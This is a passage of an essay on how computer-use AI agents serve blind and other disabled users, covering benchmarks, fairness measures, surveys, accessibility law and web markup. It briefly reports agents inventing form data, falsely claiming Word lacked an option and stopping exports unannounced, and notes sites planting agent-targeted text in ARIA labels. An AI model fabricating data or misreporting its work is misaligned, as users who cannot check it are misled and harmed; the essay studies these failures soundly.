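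- Reading and text access: 293 tasks (38%), such as reading a menu, a chart or a web page.
- Mobility and safety: 253 tasks (33%), such as detecting obstacles and planning a route.
- Questions about what a camera sees: 141 tasks (18%), such as finding an exit.
- Objects and daily operations: 91 tasks (12%), such as using a microwave.

The paper's chart shows 35% and 34% for the first two groups, which doesn't match the counts in its text. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

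A more important limitation of the counts is that the 778 tasks come from research papers, although Hu and colleagues call them "real-world assistance instances" on the conference's website. They treat the tasks' frequency as a rough guide to what people need, but acknowledge that published tasks may underrepresent what blind people do outside research. Obstacle detection suits computer vision projects, so it will appear in many papers whether or not users rank it highly. In the diary study by Kodandaram and colleagues, blind people chose their own computer tasks and often wanted help with documents and spreadsheets.

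The catalogue supports the claim that blind people want help with many tasks in which errors are hard to notice. It can't show that the failures will persist as models improve, because Hu and colleagues did not run any agent on the tasks. They base that second claim on studies of navigation. In one, blind participants used ChatGPT's live video chat, which was less reliable when the scene was moving. In another, from 2024, GPT-4o often gave wrong directions over short distances, in a test that included questions it should have declined to answer. Both studies show that the models of their time failed, but showing that progress doesn't help would require comparing at least two generations of models on the same tasks.

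The A11y-CUA study tested a stronger and a weaker model, but the weaker one did so badly, even in its normal setup, that the comparison doesn't settle the question. A better test would give several generations of agents to blind and sighted users and count the errors each group failed to notice.

### Will better models be enough?

Hu and colleagues fairly describe the opposing view that as agents become more capable and robust, they will meet blind people's needs without dedicated design. Benchmark results from the past two years give this view a lot of support. When researchers released the OSWorld benchmark in 2024, people completed 72.4% of its tasks and the best model completed 12.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stronger model in the A11y-CUA test, had reached 62.9%, according to Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues. In November 2026, the openJiuwen team at Huawei reported in *Towards Hyper Agents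 for Long-Horizon Computer Use* a score of 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified with Claude Opus 5. The benchmark version and the surrounding software may differ, but on these figures the failure rate fell from 37% to 6.5% in little more than a year.

Some of that improvement came from the software around the model. With the same model, the openJiuwen team's agent scored ten points higher than Anthropic's own agent. Before starting, the openJiuwen agent checks that the files and features named in the request exist. As it works, the software counts unsaved edits in each window, reports to the model whether each click worked, and blocks an action that keeps failing in the same way. The agent can also read a saved file back from disk instead of relying on the screen. Blind participants in the diary study ran into the failures these checks address, such as an export that stopped before the final Save and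 a false claim that Word lacked an option. The team built the checks for long tasks in general, but they would also help blind users.

Agents still do much worse on harder tests. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks and allows up to 500 steps for each, according to *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026). Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% when partly finished work earns credit and 41.7% when it doesn't. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% with partial credit and took about 40 minutes a task. The companies used different versions of the tasks and grading, so we can't use these scores to rank the models. But the 36-point gap between Fable's two scores reflects a lot of half-finished work, and it is especially hard for a blind user to find out where an agent stopped.

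Performance also varies by device. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of 300 long tasks, all three of the leading models tested beat people on Linux, but the best results were 33.5 points below human performance on iOS and 25.6 below on macOS. Many blind people use iPhones, so a high score on Linux is weak evidence of how well a model would help them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

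All these tests mainly measure competence. In one *OS-Omni* task, an agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. In another, it made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left another out. These would be mistakes for any user, and an agent could catch them by checking the resulting account or itinerary against the request. Better models should make fewer of them.

When a choice depends on an unstated preference, the resulting order can match the request perfectly and still not be what the user wanted. Such choices were common in Peng and colleagues' field study, but benchmark scores provide little information about them. The openJiuwen agent, for example, has no action for asking the user a question. If it replies in words instead of using a tool, the run ends and the benchmark grades the computer's state at that point.

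Progress may also help here. A model with access to previous orders may choose lime for a user who always buys it, and a more capable model should be better at detecting when it needs to ask. But the order history is less reliable if the earlier orders were guesses that a blind user never noticed.

In the previous section's train example, the blind user notices far fewer mistakes than the sighted user. On the example's invented figures, asking is worthwhile for the sighted user when the agent's guess is more than 33% likely to be wrong, and for the blind user when it is more than about 5% likely to be wrong. A distinct target would matter for guesses between these thresholds, where the agent should ask the blind user but not the sighted one. As models improve, more of their guesses will fall below 5%, where the agent needn't ask either user, so blind users will need different treatment in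 fewer cases.

The ratio between the two users' losses stays at seven to one whatever the chance of a wrong guess. When mistakes take longer to fix, agents will also take longer to improve past the range. If a wrong choice takes 100 hours to fix, asking the blind user is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 0.05%, and few agents will have an error rate below that soon.

Hu and colleagues go further and argue that more autonomy and confidence can make things worse for people who can't detect errors. The only source they cite for this is a demonstration of a tool for exploring street images, which is weak support, but the idea is plausible. Suppose an agent gets 20% of tasks wrong and its wary user catches 80% of the errors, so 4% of tasks are wrong without the user knowing. A better agent gets only 5% wrong, but its user rarely checks and catches only 10% of the errors, so the share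 of undetected errors rises to 4.5% of tasks. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens with real agents.

The paper is too pessimistic about agents' capabilities. Better agents are eliminating many errors that come from lack of skill, including some that are especially bad for blind users. The paper is more convincing about the choices agents make without telling the user, because even a very capable agent has to decide when to mention them.

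### Is it only an interface problem?

Another objection is that the difficulty lies in human-computer interaction, so better screen-reader support and clearer dialogue would be enough without changing the underlying agent. Some of the failures already described fit this view well. Tara could not reach ChatGPT's virtual browser with a screen reader, and Comet made no sound during a long wait. The openJiuwen software already records which clicks worked and which windows have unsaved edits, but it gives this information only to the model. Giving it to a blind user as well would only require changing the interface.

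Hu and colleagues reply that an agent makes decisions as well as displaying them. Excessive autonomy, misplaced confidence and unsafe actions all arise before anything reaches the interface. They add that some agents have no way to represent a disabled user's requirements. A route planner may have no setting for avoiding unlit crossings, and an image-reading tool may return a confidence score but be unable to decline to answer. A better interface could let users state these requirements, but the agent still couldn't act on them.

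Whether an interface can fix a failure depends largely on what information the agent has already found. If an agent finds three drinks at the same price and picks one, a better interface can mention the other two. If the agent stops looking after the first, no interface can mention the others. Comet's invented form data is an intermediate case. An interface could read every entry aloud before submission so that the user could catch the inventions, but the user would then have to check the whole form, and it would be better for the agent not to make up data.

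Researchers could find out how much each kind of change contributes by testing one agent in four versions: with both Morae's pauses and its accessible feedback, with each alone, and with neither. The diary study gives a hint, since participants who had OLLA's accessible layer still wanted the agent to ask before important steps.

The authors' reply works for decisions, but it doesn't mean companies must train new models. Morae's pauses came from instructions to an ordinary model, so a product team could make the same kind of change without retraining, if someone had made good decisions for blind users part of the team's job.

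### Universal design and the average user

Perhaps the remedies should be for everyone. The architect Ronald Mace introduced the term universal design in 1985. *The Principles of Universal Design*, which he and colleagues at North Carolina State University published in 1997, defines it as designing products and environments that all people can use, as far as possible, without adaptation or specialised design. Two of its seven principles apply directly to agents. A design should communicate necessary information whatever the user's sensory abilities, and limit the harm from accidental actions. A universally designed agent would announce its progress to every user in both sound and text, and ask for confirmation before serious steps.

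This objection grows stronger as agents improve. Few sighted people will watch an agent for 40 minutes, and some products now work in the background while the user does something else. The openJiuwen agent chooses at each step between clicking and running a command, and a command that edits a file may show nothing on the screen. Sighted users are therefore losing the easy supervision that developers assumed they had. Colazzo and Anzillotti expect improvements made for visually impaired people to benefit a broader population for much the same reason. Hu and colleagues partly agree, since they describe blind people's tasks as a stress test for agents in general.

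The objection is right about remedies that take little time. An agent that states the date before it pays helps both a blind user and a distracted sighted one, and delays them only a few seconds. Questions from the agent are harder to share across all users because they take everyone's time but help some people far more than others.

Suppose 5% of an agent's users are blind, the rest are sighted, and all of them book the train in the example, where the agent has a 10% chance of picking the wrong date. If the agent doesn't ask, a sighted user loses 0.6 minutes on average and a blind user loses 4.2, for an average of 0.78 minutes across all users. Asking takes everyone 2 minutes. A company that chooses a single setting by the average will choose not to ask, although asking would save each blind user an average of 2.2 minutes. Blind people would have to make up 39% of users before asking lowered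 the average time lost.

The best reply to the universal designer is therefore to offer everyone the same features, such as the spoken date and the option of being asked more often, but to measure results separately for users with disabilities. The company needs to know how blind users fare under the default setting, and it can't learn that from an average that mostly reflects the majority.

### The risk of a separate version

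A product that singles out disabled users may also serve them worse. W3C's first web accessibility guidelines, from 1999, told developers to offer an alternative accessible page only when other solutions failed, and warned that companies generally update such pages less often than the main ones. A screen-reader edition of an agent could likewise get each new feature months after the main product.

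Separate versions can also single out their users. One of the 1997 principles is to avoid segregating or stigmatising any user. For *In the Shadow of Misperception* (2011), Shinohara and Wobbrock interviewed 20 people about assistive technology and found that some devices identified their users as disabled. They also found that access mattered more to people than avoiding self-consciousness. This suggests that many people would prefer a conspicuous tool that works to a discreet one that doesn't, though it doesn't make the stigma acceptable.

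A distinct design target doesn't require a separate version. A company can set a maximum rate for errors that screen-reader users don't notice and test the ordinary product against it. If the product needs different settings, they can be named for what they do, such as "ask before paying" or "read out choices", and anyone can turn them on without disclosing a disability.

A shared product does not protect people from neglect either. In 2026, the Agent Mode menu on ChatGPT's main website stopped working reliably with the screen reader NVDA. Testing with a screen reader before each release would have a good chance of catching such a fault in either the main product or a special edition.

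### Too varied to be one target

Disabled people differ so much that a single design target might not describe any of them. For example, a voice-only agent can suit a blind person but exclude someone who stutters. People also differ within a single group. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recorded blind and low-vision people doing the same task in different ways.

In *Ability-Based Design* (2011), Wobbrock, Kane and colleagues argue that designers should start from what a person can do instead of what disability the person has. If someone performs poorly with a system, the designer should change the system rather than expect the person to adapt. Under the less strict principles, a system may also adjust itself to the person's measured performance and circumstances, let the person inspect and override those adjustments, and run on affordable, widely available equipment. One of their examples,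 SUPPLE, measures how well a person can point, drag and click, then generates a layout to suit those movements.

An ability-based agent's settings would depend on how the user can check its work, how long they take to answer a question and how much effort a correction requires. Two people with the same diagnosis might get different settings, and a blind user might get the same speech settings as a sighted person who is driving.

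An agent that adjusted fully to each user would be hard to test. Five yes-or-no abilities, such as whether a person can see the screen or answer quickly, give 32 combinations. Estimating a success rate to within about ten percentage points can take around 100 attempts, so testing every combination would take about 3,200. Testing five groups, each defined by a single limitation, would take about 500 and is a better starting point. It would still miss problems that arise only when limitations combine, as they do for someone who can neither see the screen nor speak clearly. Such combinations matter because many of the disabled people in Intopia's survey had more than one condition.

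The members of a target group need to share only the limitation being tested. Blind people use very different shortcuts, but none of them can see that a slide has turned purple, and a company can measure how often an agent fails to tell the user about such an error. The differences among disabled people are a good reason to reject a single accessible mode and a single overall score, but not a good reason to report no results at all.

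### How strong a target each argument supports

The failure of the three assumptions is a reason to give blind and visually impaired users their own success criteria and reported results within the ordinary product. Hu and colleagues provide no direct evidence about people with motor, speech, hearing or cognitive disabilities. At a minimum, general testing should include these groups, and the effort needed to correct errors already gives a company reason to measure results separately for people with motor disabilities.

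The argument that general progress will also help disabled users supports including them in general testing without separate criteria for errors of competence, such as a duplicated bank transfer, as long as the tests include the devices they use. A company would still need separate results for disabled users to tell whether progress had reached them. Separate criteria remain necessary for choices that depend on a preference the user hasn't stated, because the best moment to ask varies from user to user.

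If the interface objection were entirely right, a well-tested accessible layer such as OLLA, the separate-mode version of the target, would be enough. The reply to that objection supports separate criteria for the agent's decisions, whatever its interface. Universal design favours inclusion and shared features, but averages can hide how a product performs for users with disabilities, so even a shared product needs separate results for them.

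The risk of neglect and stigma is an argument only against a separate product or mode. Disabled people's needs vary, which is a reason to avoid a single mode for all of them and to report separate results for people with different abilities. A separate product still makes sense for people who can't use the ordinary one at all, such as a blind user who needs an agent that works without a screen. Even then, the company would have to test it against the same standards of success and keep its features up to date.

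## When unequal performance is unfair or unlawful

If companies published separate results for disabled users, many would probably show their agents performing worse for those users. That alone would not make the agents unfair. Listening to three product descriptions takes longer than glancing at three pictures, and good design can only shorten the listening. A screen-reader user has a stronger complaint if they have to hunt for the agent's answer because nobody tested the page. Whether a difference is unfair depends on the comparison used and on who could have improved the results. The legal tests are narrower, so an agent can treat people unfairly without breaking the law.

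### Two baselines

Comparing a disabled person's results with and without the agent shows whether it helps them, and comparing their results with those of a non-disabled person who also uses it shows whether it helps both equally. An agent can do well on one comparison and poorly on the other.

In the A11y-CUA recordings, sighted people averaged 92 seconds per task, and blind and low-vision people averaged 211. Suppose agents cut these times to a hypothetical 30 and 120 seconds.

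| | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted person | 92 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Blind or low-vision person | 211 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Difference | 119 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Ratio | 2.3 | 4.0 |

The agent saves the blind person 91 seconds a task and the sighted person 62, so the difference between their times shrinks. But the blind person now takes 4 times as long as the sighted person, up from 2.3, because the agent cuts the sighted person's time by 67% and the blind person's by only 43%.

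Whether the minutes or the ratio matters depends on what the time is for. Someone who does 20 such tasks a week at home mostly cares about the minutes. The blind person saves half an hour a week, and the gap with the sighted person shrinks from 40 minutes to 30, so the higher ratio does them no harm.

When workers compete on speed, an agent that makes everyone faster can still leave some of them poorer. Suppose a client pays per task and lowers the price until a sighted worker using the agent earns the same $40 an hour as before. A blind worker whose speed improved less would then see their earnings fall from about $17 an hour to $10, even though the agent made them faster.

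When a task has a time limit, whether the blind person can finish within it matters more than the difference or the ratio. If a test allows 150 seconds a question, the agent lets them finish a task they otherwise couldn't, but if it allows 100 seconds, the agent makes no difference to whether they pass. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) reports that time limits do exclude people, based on a survey of 1,735 American adults, 1,070 of them disabled, between July and October 2025. Its chapter *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* reports that 14 disabled job seekers (10%) and three non-disabled ones (5%) said they had too little time for an automated test or interview. These numbers are too small to establish the size of the difference between the two groups.

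A company can also choose the measure that makes its agent look fairer. Suppose the agent's success rate rises from 90% to 99% for sighted users and from 80% to 97% for blind users. The gap falls from ten percentage points to two, but the agent goes from failing blind users twice as often as sighted users to failing them three times as often. Readers can calculate both comparisons if the company publishes the success rates for each group.

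### Separating unfair differences from the rest

The blind person's 120 seconds might consist of 30 seconds for the agent's work, 40 for hearing its question and result, and 50 for finding the result because the agent left the keyboard focus at the top of the page. The company could remove most of those 50 seconds with a small software change. Removing all of them would reduce the task to 70 seconds and bring the ratio back to 2.3.

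A reasonable test is that a difference is unfair if people face it because of a disability and the company could reduce it at a reasonable cost but hasn't. By this test, the 50 seconds are unfair, but much of the listening time is not. People will disagree about what cost is reasonable, and a large company can afford more than a volunteer project. But a company that has never measured the difference has little basis for saying that reducing it would cost too much.

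The main objection to demanding equality is that it could hold back a useful tool. Suppose a regulator banned any agent that raised the ratio above 2.3. The company could comply by slowing the agent to 52 seconds for sighted users, which would help nobody, or by withholding it, which would make each task take the blind user 91 seconds longer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Many of those it persuades favour prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to improvements for whoever is worse off. On that view, the company should release the agent and then work on reducing the blind user's 120 seconds before trying to cut the sighted user's 30 seconds to 25.

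This objection is a good reply to a strict demand for equal results, but it assumes that the blind person can still do the task the old way. If a bank introduces an agent and closes its telephone line, a customer who relied on the telephone may be worse off. The objection justifies releasing an imperfect agent, but not removing the alternatives.

The harm a ban would do also depends on those alternatives. One person in the foundation's survey wanted vendors to test AI captions on people with different speech characteristics, publish the results and withdraw models that performed inequitably until they improved. Human captioners can often do that job, and 64% of the caption users surveyed thought human captions were better, so withdrawing a bad model might do them little harm. Withdrawing an agent would do much more harm to a blind person who can't use a website at all without it.

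### Costs that success rates leave out

The times given so far apply only if the agent's work is correct and nobody needs to check it. The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed people about other AI tools that pose the same problem, though it did not study computer-use agents. In *Innovation for Access*, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) analysed the survey answers of 622 people who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud. Of the 290 blind and low-vision users, 61 (21%) said that an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 29 of the 332 sighted users (9%).

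Blind and low-vision users were 2.4 times as likely as sighted users to report harm from the tools. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest this is because blind users can't check the picture for themselves and more often use the tools for financial or medical information. Frequency of use may matter just as much. About half of the blind and low-vision users used the tools every day, compared with 9% of the sighted users. If daily use is counted as 365 times a year, weekly use as 52 and anything rarer as 12, the blind and low-vision group used the tools nearly four times as often. So the tools may have been no more harmful to them per use.

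Even if each use of a tool is equally risky for everyone, people who depend on it every day suffer more from the same error rate, so the difference between blind and sighted users still matters. In that case, making the tool more accurate helps blind people most, without any special treatment. If errors do more damage when the user can't see them, the tool also needs better ways to check for errors.

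The survey also misses every mistake that people never noticed. Among disabled users, 59% called image descriptions "mostly accurate", compared with 52% of non-disabled users. For captions, the figures were 50% and 59%. The foundation takes this as a sign that disabled people detect errors more easily in captions than in image descriptions. That is plausible, but only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users were deaf or hard of hearing. The others could compare the captions with the sound, so the result is weak evidence of what deaf people notice.

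Checking an AI tool's answers takes time and sometimes another person's help. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) reports interviews with 26 blind people about AI tools that describe their surroundings. The interviewees tried the tools first in familiar, low-risk places, compared several apps and devices, relied on their other senses, and chose when to involve a sighted person. In the foundation's survey, someone who used AI to fill in inaccessible tax forms avoided serious mistakes only by checking the information with a human. Another person asked how to use a tube of cream and was told to chew four tablets twice a day, an error absurd enough to catch.

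Some people pay for this help. One blind or low-vision worker had to take an English test that warned against having other programs open, so they closed their screen reader and "hired a friend to click the necessary buttons with the mouse". The survey does not report how much people spend on help, and success rates don't include this cost.

Checking time and unnoticed errors can reverse the result of the first comparison. Suppose the blind person spends 45 seconds checking each 120-second task, and in 2% of tasks the agent makes an error that the person doesn't notice and would not have made alone. If each error wastes an hour, that adds an average of 72 seconds per task. The total is 237 seconds, compared with 211 without the agent. A sighted person who checks in 5 seconds and misses errors in 0.3% of tasks would average about 46 seconds, half their original time. The agent would then save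 the sighted person time but slow the blind person down, even though it completes the same share of tasks for both.

Loss of privacy is a further drawback. According to the foundation's chapter *Privacy Concerns*, 60% of blind and low-vision users of image description would rather have an AI tool than a human read sensitive information to them if the tool did not save or share the images. Only 16% would if it shared them with a technology company. Sighted users answered similarly, at 55% and 21%. A computer-use agent that sends screenshots to a company's servers is closer to the second case. However, users also lose privacy if they ask a neighbour to read a bank statement to them instead.

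People may use AI heavily without thinking the trade-off is fair. *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it* (2026) reports on seven focus groups in which 20 people with various disabilities discussed generative AI. They valued the independence and efficiency it gave them, but many were sceptical and kept using it because they needed to.

### Voice agents and speech disabilities

Voice control helps some people who can't easily use a keyboard, but software recognises some of these people's speech badly. One cause is dysarthria, a group of speech disorders in which damage to the nerves or muscles makes speech slurred, nasal or irregular in pace. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites earlier studies in which word error rates often exceeded 30% for moderate dysarthria and 60% for severe dysarthria. The word error rate is the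 number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said.

For an agent, it matters which words are wrong. In "Book a train to Leeds next Friday for two people", the most important words are "train", "Leeds", "next", "Friday" and "two". If each word has a 5% chance of being wrong, all five are correct 77% of the time. With a 30% chance of error per word, this falls to 17%, and with a 60% chance, to 1%. Real systems should do better, because errors tend to cluster and a language model can guess some words from context. But context won't help if the software transcribes "Tuesday" as "Thursday". The agent may then correctly follow the transcript and book Thursday, and a test that starts from the transcript would record a success.

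Training the software on a person's own voice can help, but the person has to supply recordings before the software works properly. The benchmark paper treats this as a barrier to access because it puts more work on the people the software already serves worst.

Stuttering poses different problems. *STEAMROLLER* (2026), which presents a system for recognising stuttered speech, lists five forms: blocks, drawn-out sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections such as "um". An agent may cut people off during a silent block or mistake a repeated number for a longer one. The paper tests speech recognition on artificially generated stuttering, which is easy to produce in large amounts but may differ from real stuttering and can't show how tiring it is to repeat a request.

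Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct transcript. If someone says "t-t-two tickets", a speech therapist may want every repeated sound, while an agent needs only "two tickets". *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) proposes using two reference transcripts instead of one to score software that transcribes atypical speech. For an agent, an even better test would be whether it did what the speaker meant.

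No one appears to have published such a test with people who stutter or have dysarthria directing a computer-use agent. The closest evidence is the American Foundation for the Blind's collection of reports from people who use voice assistants. People with speech disabilities, deaf and hard-of-hearing people and people with accents had particular trouble, and participants described repeating themselves, changing how they spoke or faking another accent. One assistant misheard a dictated text and sent profanity to the user's colleague. Harm from such mistakes was described by 121 disabled and 76 non-disabled people, but the foundation does not give the number of users in each group, so we can't compare the rates.

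### What nobody has measured

For several groups, there is too little evidence even to say how large the difference in performance is.

| Group | Closest evidence | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Motor disabilities | Text entry in virtual reality and with communication aids | Whether an agent saves effort once the user has corrected it by switch, voice or eye gaze |
| Cognitive and learning disabilities | Survey comments about learning to use AI | Whether users understand an agent's questions and remember what they asked for |
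| Deaf and hard-of-hearing people | Harm from caption errors | Whether an agent handles uncaptioned video or a security code that arrives by telephone |
| Deafblind people | None on agents | Whether someone can supervise an agent by braille alone |

In Hanuschock and Silverman's analysis, 13 of 54 deaf or hard-of-hearing caption users (24%) reported a harmful mistake, compared with 14 of 315 non-disabled users (4%). The difference is large, but the sample is small and the result concerns captions. Deaf people whose first language is a sign language may find an agent's long written explanations tiring, which a caption study would not show.

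Several features that help other blind users may not help deafblind people. They may not hear the tone that Morae plays when the agent pauses, and they need confirmations in braille instead of speech. A braille display usually shows a single short line, so comparing three flights takes a lot of scrolling, and a temporary message may disappear before they read it.

Only 27 people in the survey used a communication aid that speaks for them. Another participant called AI captions "horrible" at transcribing speech from some of these devices, so a voice-only agent might also fail to understand that speech.

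### What disability organisations want

No disability organisation appears to have published a position specifically on computer-use agents. The American Foundation for the Blind comes closest, with a survey that defines AI broadly enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and self-driving cars. The foundation recommends that every platform that uses AI be fully accessible, and that companies tell users how accurate the results are. In *Innovation for Access*, it also asks companies to test with disabled people, employ them as designers, and offer tools that keep sensitive data on the user's device.

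The foundation wants disabled people to be able to use both mainstream and specialised tools, so it does not choose between a shared product and a separate one. Its recommendations in *Innovation for Access* would improve overall results, but the foundation does not ask companies to publish separate results for disabled users. A working group of 19 disability organisations helped shape the survey's questions, though that doesn't mean they endorse the recommendations.

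Euan's Guide, a British charity that publishes reviews of accessible places, quoted respondents to its survey on AI. One feared that the government would use it to decide on disability benefits without human oversight or recourse. Another warned against assuming that AI will help all disabled people. These are individual opinions about AI in general, and an organisation might take a different view of an agent that its members control.

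### Who the law covers

American law mostly puts duties on organisations that offer or use agents, while EU law also covers some companies that make agents. A disabled person who uses an agent privately has none of these duties. Whether a website may block that person's agent is a separate dispute.

| Law | Who must comply | When |
|---|---|---|
| Section 508 | US federal agencies | Now |
| ADA Title II, web and app rule | US state and local governments | From 26 April 2027 or 26 April 2028, depending on size |
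| ADA Title III | US businesses open to the public | Now |
| European Accessibility Act | Companies that offer listed products and services | Since 28 June 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 16(l) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(5) | Providers and deployers that must disclose the use of AI | Since 2 August 2026 |

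Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy, build and use accessible technology, with some exceptions. It doesn't directly bind the makers of agents, but they may lose government customers if their agents are inaccessible. The Section 508 standards include the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) and broader criteria, such as having at least one way to operate a product without vision.

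Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers employers, who may have to provide an alternative if an employee can't use the company's agent. Title II covers state and local governments. In 2024, the Department of Justice set a technical standard for their websites and apps, which larger governments had to meet by 24 April 2026. Four days before that date, the department extended the deadlines to 26 April 2027 for governments serving 50,000 people or more, and to 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and special districts (*Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability*, 2026). The ADA's general ban on discrimination still applies during the extension.

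Title III of the ADA covers businesses that serve the public. Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* explains that both the Department of Justice and private plaintiffs can enforce it. Courts disagree about whether it covers businesses that exist only online. Reiter and Mazanec's *Website Accessibility Under the ADA and Local Laws* (2026) notes that some courts require a connection to a physical place, and that a California appeals court has ruled that online-only businesses' websites fall outside Title III. A supermarket that adds an agent to its website may therefore have a duty under Title III, while the agent's maker, if it operates only online, can dispute that it has one.

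The European Accessibility Act applies only to the products and services on its list. According to the directive's *General provisions*, these include consumer computers and their operating systems, consumer banking, e-commerce, and passenger transport websites and apps. AI agents aren't on the list, but the law can cover an agent that is part of a listed product or service. The clearest example is a bank's own payment agent. The law firm Freshfields advises judging each online service by its purpose and function, and notes that companies outside the EU are covered if they offer a listed service there.

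A general-purpose agent is harder to classify. The directive defines e-commerce as a service provided online, at a consumer's individual request, "with a view to concluding a consumer contract". An agent that sells things inside its own chat window seems to fit this definition. But the maker of an agent that navigates another company's online shop could argue that only the shop provides the e-commerce service.

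*Article 16* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to meet the EU's accessibility rules. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes, for example, software for selecting job applicants. A shopping assistant would not normally qualify. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed the duties of high-risk providers until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Even then, Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act* explains, the accessibility duty applies where a system already falls within the scope of EU accessibility law. Recital 80, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers more broadly to universal design for all new technologies, but a recital explains a law and doesn't create a separate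 duty.

Article 50 covers more agents but requires less of them. People must be informed when they are dealing with AI, and under Article 50(5) that information must meet the applicable accessibility requirements. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents that make bookings, purchases or contracts, which should disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. They should also identify themselves to their own users at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation or report back. A tone may help visually impaired users recognise the agent but isn't enough by itself.

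The guidelines are not binding and are ambiguous about accessibility. They describe clear information as accessible to disabled people, but also state that Article 50 adds no accessibility requirements to those in other laws. A company whose agent falls outside the European Accessibility Act could rely on the second statement, but it would risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

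### An approval button that a keyboard can't reach

Suppose an agent stops before a payment and shows an "Approve" button that works only with a mouse. A blind user can't press it, and neither can a sighted person who uses a switch that imitates a keyboard. It fails one of WCAG's most basic requirements, that people can operate everything from a keyboard, but the legal consequences depend on whose agent it is:

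- A US federal agency would generally breach Section 508 by deploying it, unless an exception applied.
- A city of 200,000 people would breach the new web rule from 26 April 2027. Before then, a resident could still complain that the city was excluding them under the ADA's general rules.
- A US shop with physical premises would be open to a Title III claim. A company that offers the agent only online might escape one in some courts.
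- A bank serving consumers in the EU has had to make its payment process accessible since 28 June 2025. The maker of a general-purpose agent might dispute that the law applies to its product.

Article 50(5) would not be enough, because it covers the notice users receive and not the control they use to approve. The agent could tell a blind user in accessible text that an AI system is asking for their approval, and still give them no way to approve.

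### An accessible agent whose errors harm blind users more

Now suppose every button and message works with a screen reader, and the agent chooses the wrong travel date equally often for everyone. Blind users notice the mistake less often and lose more money. This difference can be at least as harmful as the faulty button, and it is much harder to challenge in law.

WCAG requires web pages that handle financial transactions to let people reverse them, have their entries checked for errors, or review and correct the details before submitting. A travel website can meet this requirement with a summary page. But if an agent reads the summary and clicks "Confirm" for its user, the website still complies even though the user never reviewed the details.

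It isn't clear who should be held responsible for that. At a W3C meeting in April 2026, a participant reviewing the *Accessibility Guidelines Group Charter* (2026) asked who is responsible for accessibility when an AI browser reads the page and also fills in information. The other participants thought the question was worth raising but did not answer it.

American courts have been reluctant to treat unequal results as discrimination in themselves. In Alexander v. Choate (1985), disabled patients challenged Tennessee's plan to have Medicaid, the public health programme, pay for only 14 days in hospital a year. About 27% of disabled patients who used hospital services had needed more than that, compared with 8% of others. The Supreme Court allowed the limit, holding that Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act required meaningful access to the benefit but did not guarantee equal results. Courts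 often interpret the ADA similarly.

A blind user would therefore probably do better to challenge a specific decision than the overall error rate. Title II's regulations forbid governments to provide a service that is less effective in giving disabled people an equal opportunity to get the same result. A resident could argue that a city's booking agent fails this test because it never states the date before paying, and ask the city to fix that. The change would be easy to make, so a refusal would be hard to defend. No court appears to have decided such a case about an agent.

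The European Accessibility Act doesn't set a maximum difference in error rates, so it offers little more help once the interface meets its requirements. Hogan Lovells point to product liability as another route, since a company can foresee that disabled people will use its product and may miss a poorly communicated warning. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not pure financial loss or discrimination alone. A blind person injured by taking a wrong dose that an agent read out might have a claim under it, but one who only lost the price of a train ticket would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

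## What websites expose to screen readers and to agents

Companies that make agents rarely control the websites those agents visit. Site operators decide whether a button has a name, whether a form works from the keyboard and, in some cases, whether agents may use the site. Agents give operators a commercial reason to build the well-structured pages that disabled people have long asked for, but new standards may let them serve agents without improving the page for anyone else.

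### Where people's and agents' needs overlap

When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, it told site owners in a help page, *Publishers and Developers*, that the Atlas agent interpreted pages partly through ARIA, a set of code attributes that also gives assistive technology the roles, names and states of page elements. OpenAI recommended descriptive labels on buttons, menus and forms. Atlas has since closed, and by the end of November 2026 OpenAI had replaced the page with *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, which did not include this advice.

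The advice had critics from the start. Roselli (2025), in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, argued that it would make the web worse. ARIA can change what a screen reader speaks without changing what anyone sees, which makes it easy to abuse. A shop could give its "Buy" button the hidden name "Buy the top-rated waterproof jacket with free delivery" to attract agents, and blind visitors would have to listen to the advertisement. At a W3C meeting in June 2026, a participant reported that people were already putting text meant for agents into ARIA attributes (W3C, *Incubation*, 2026).

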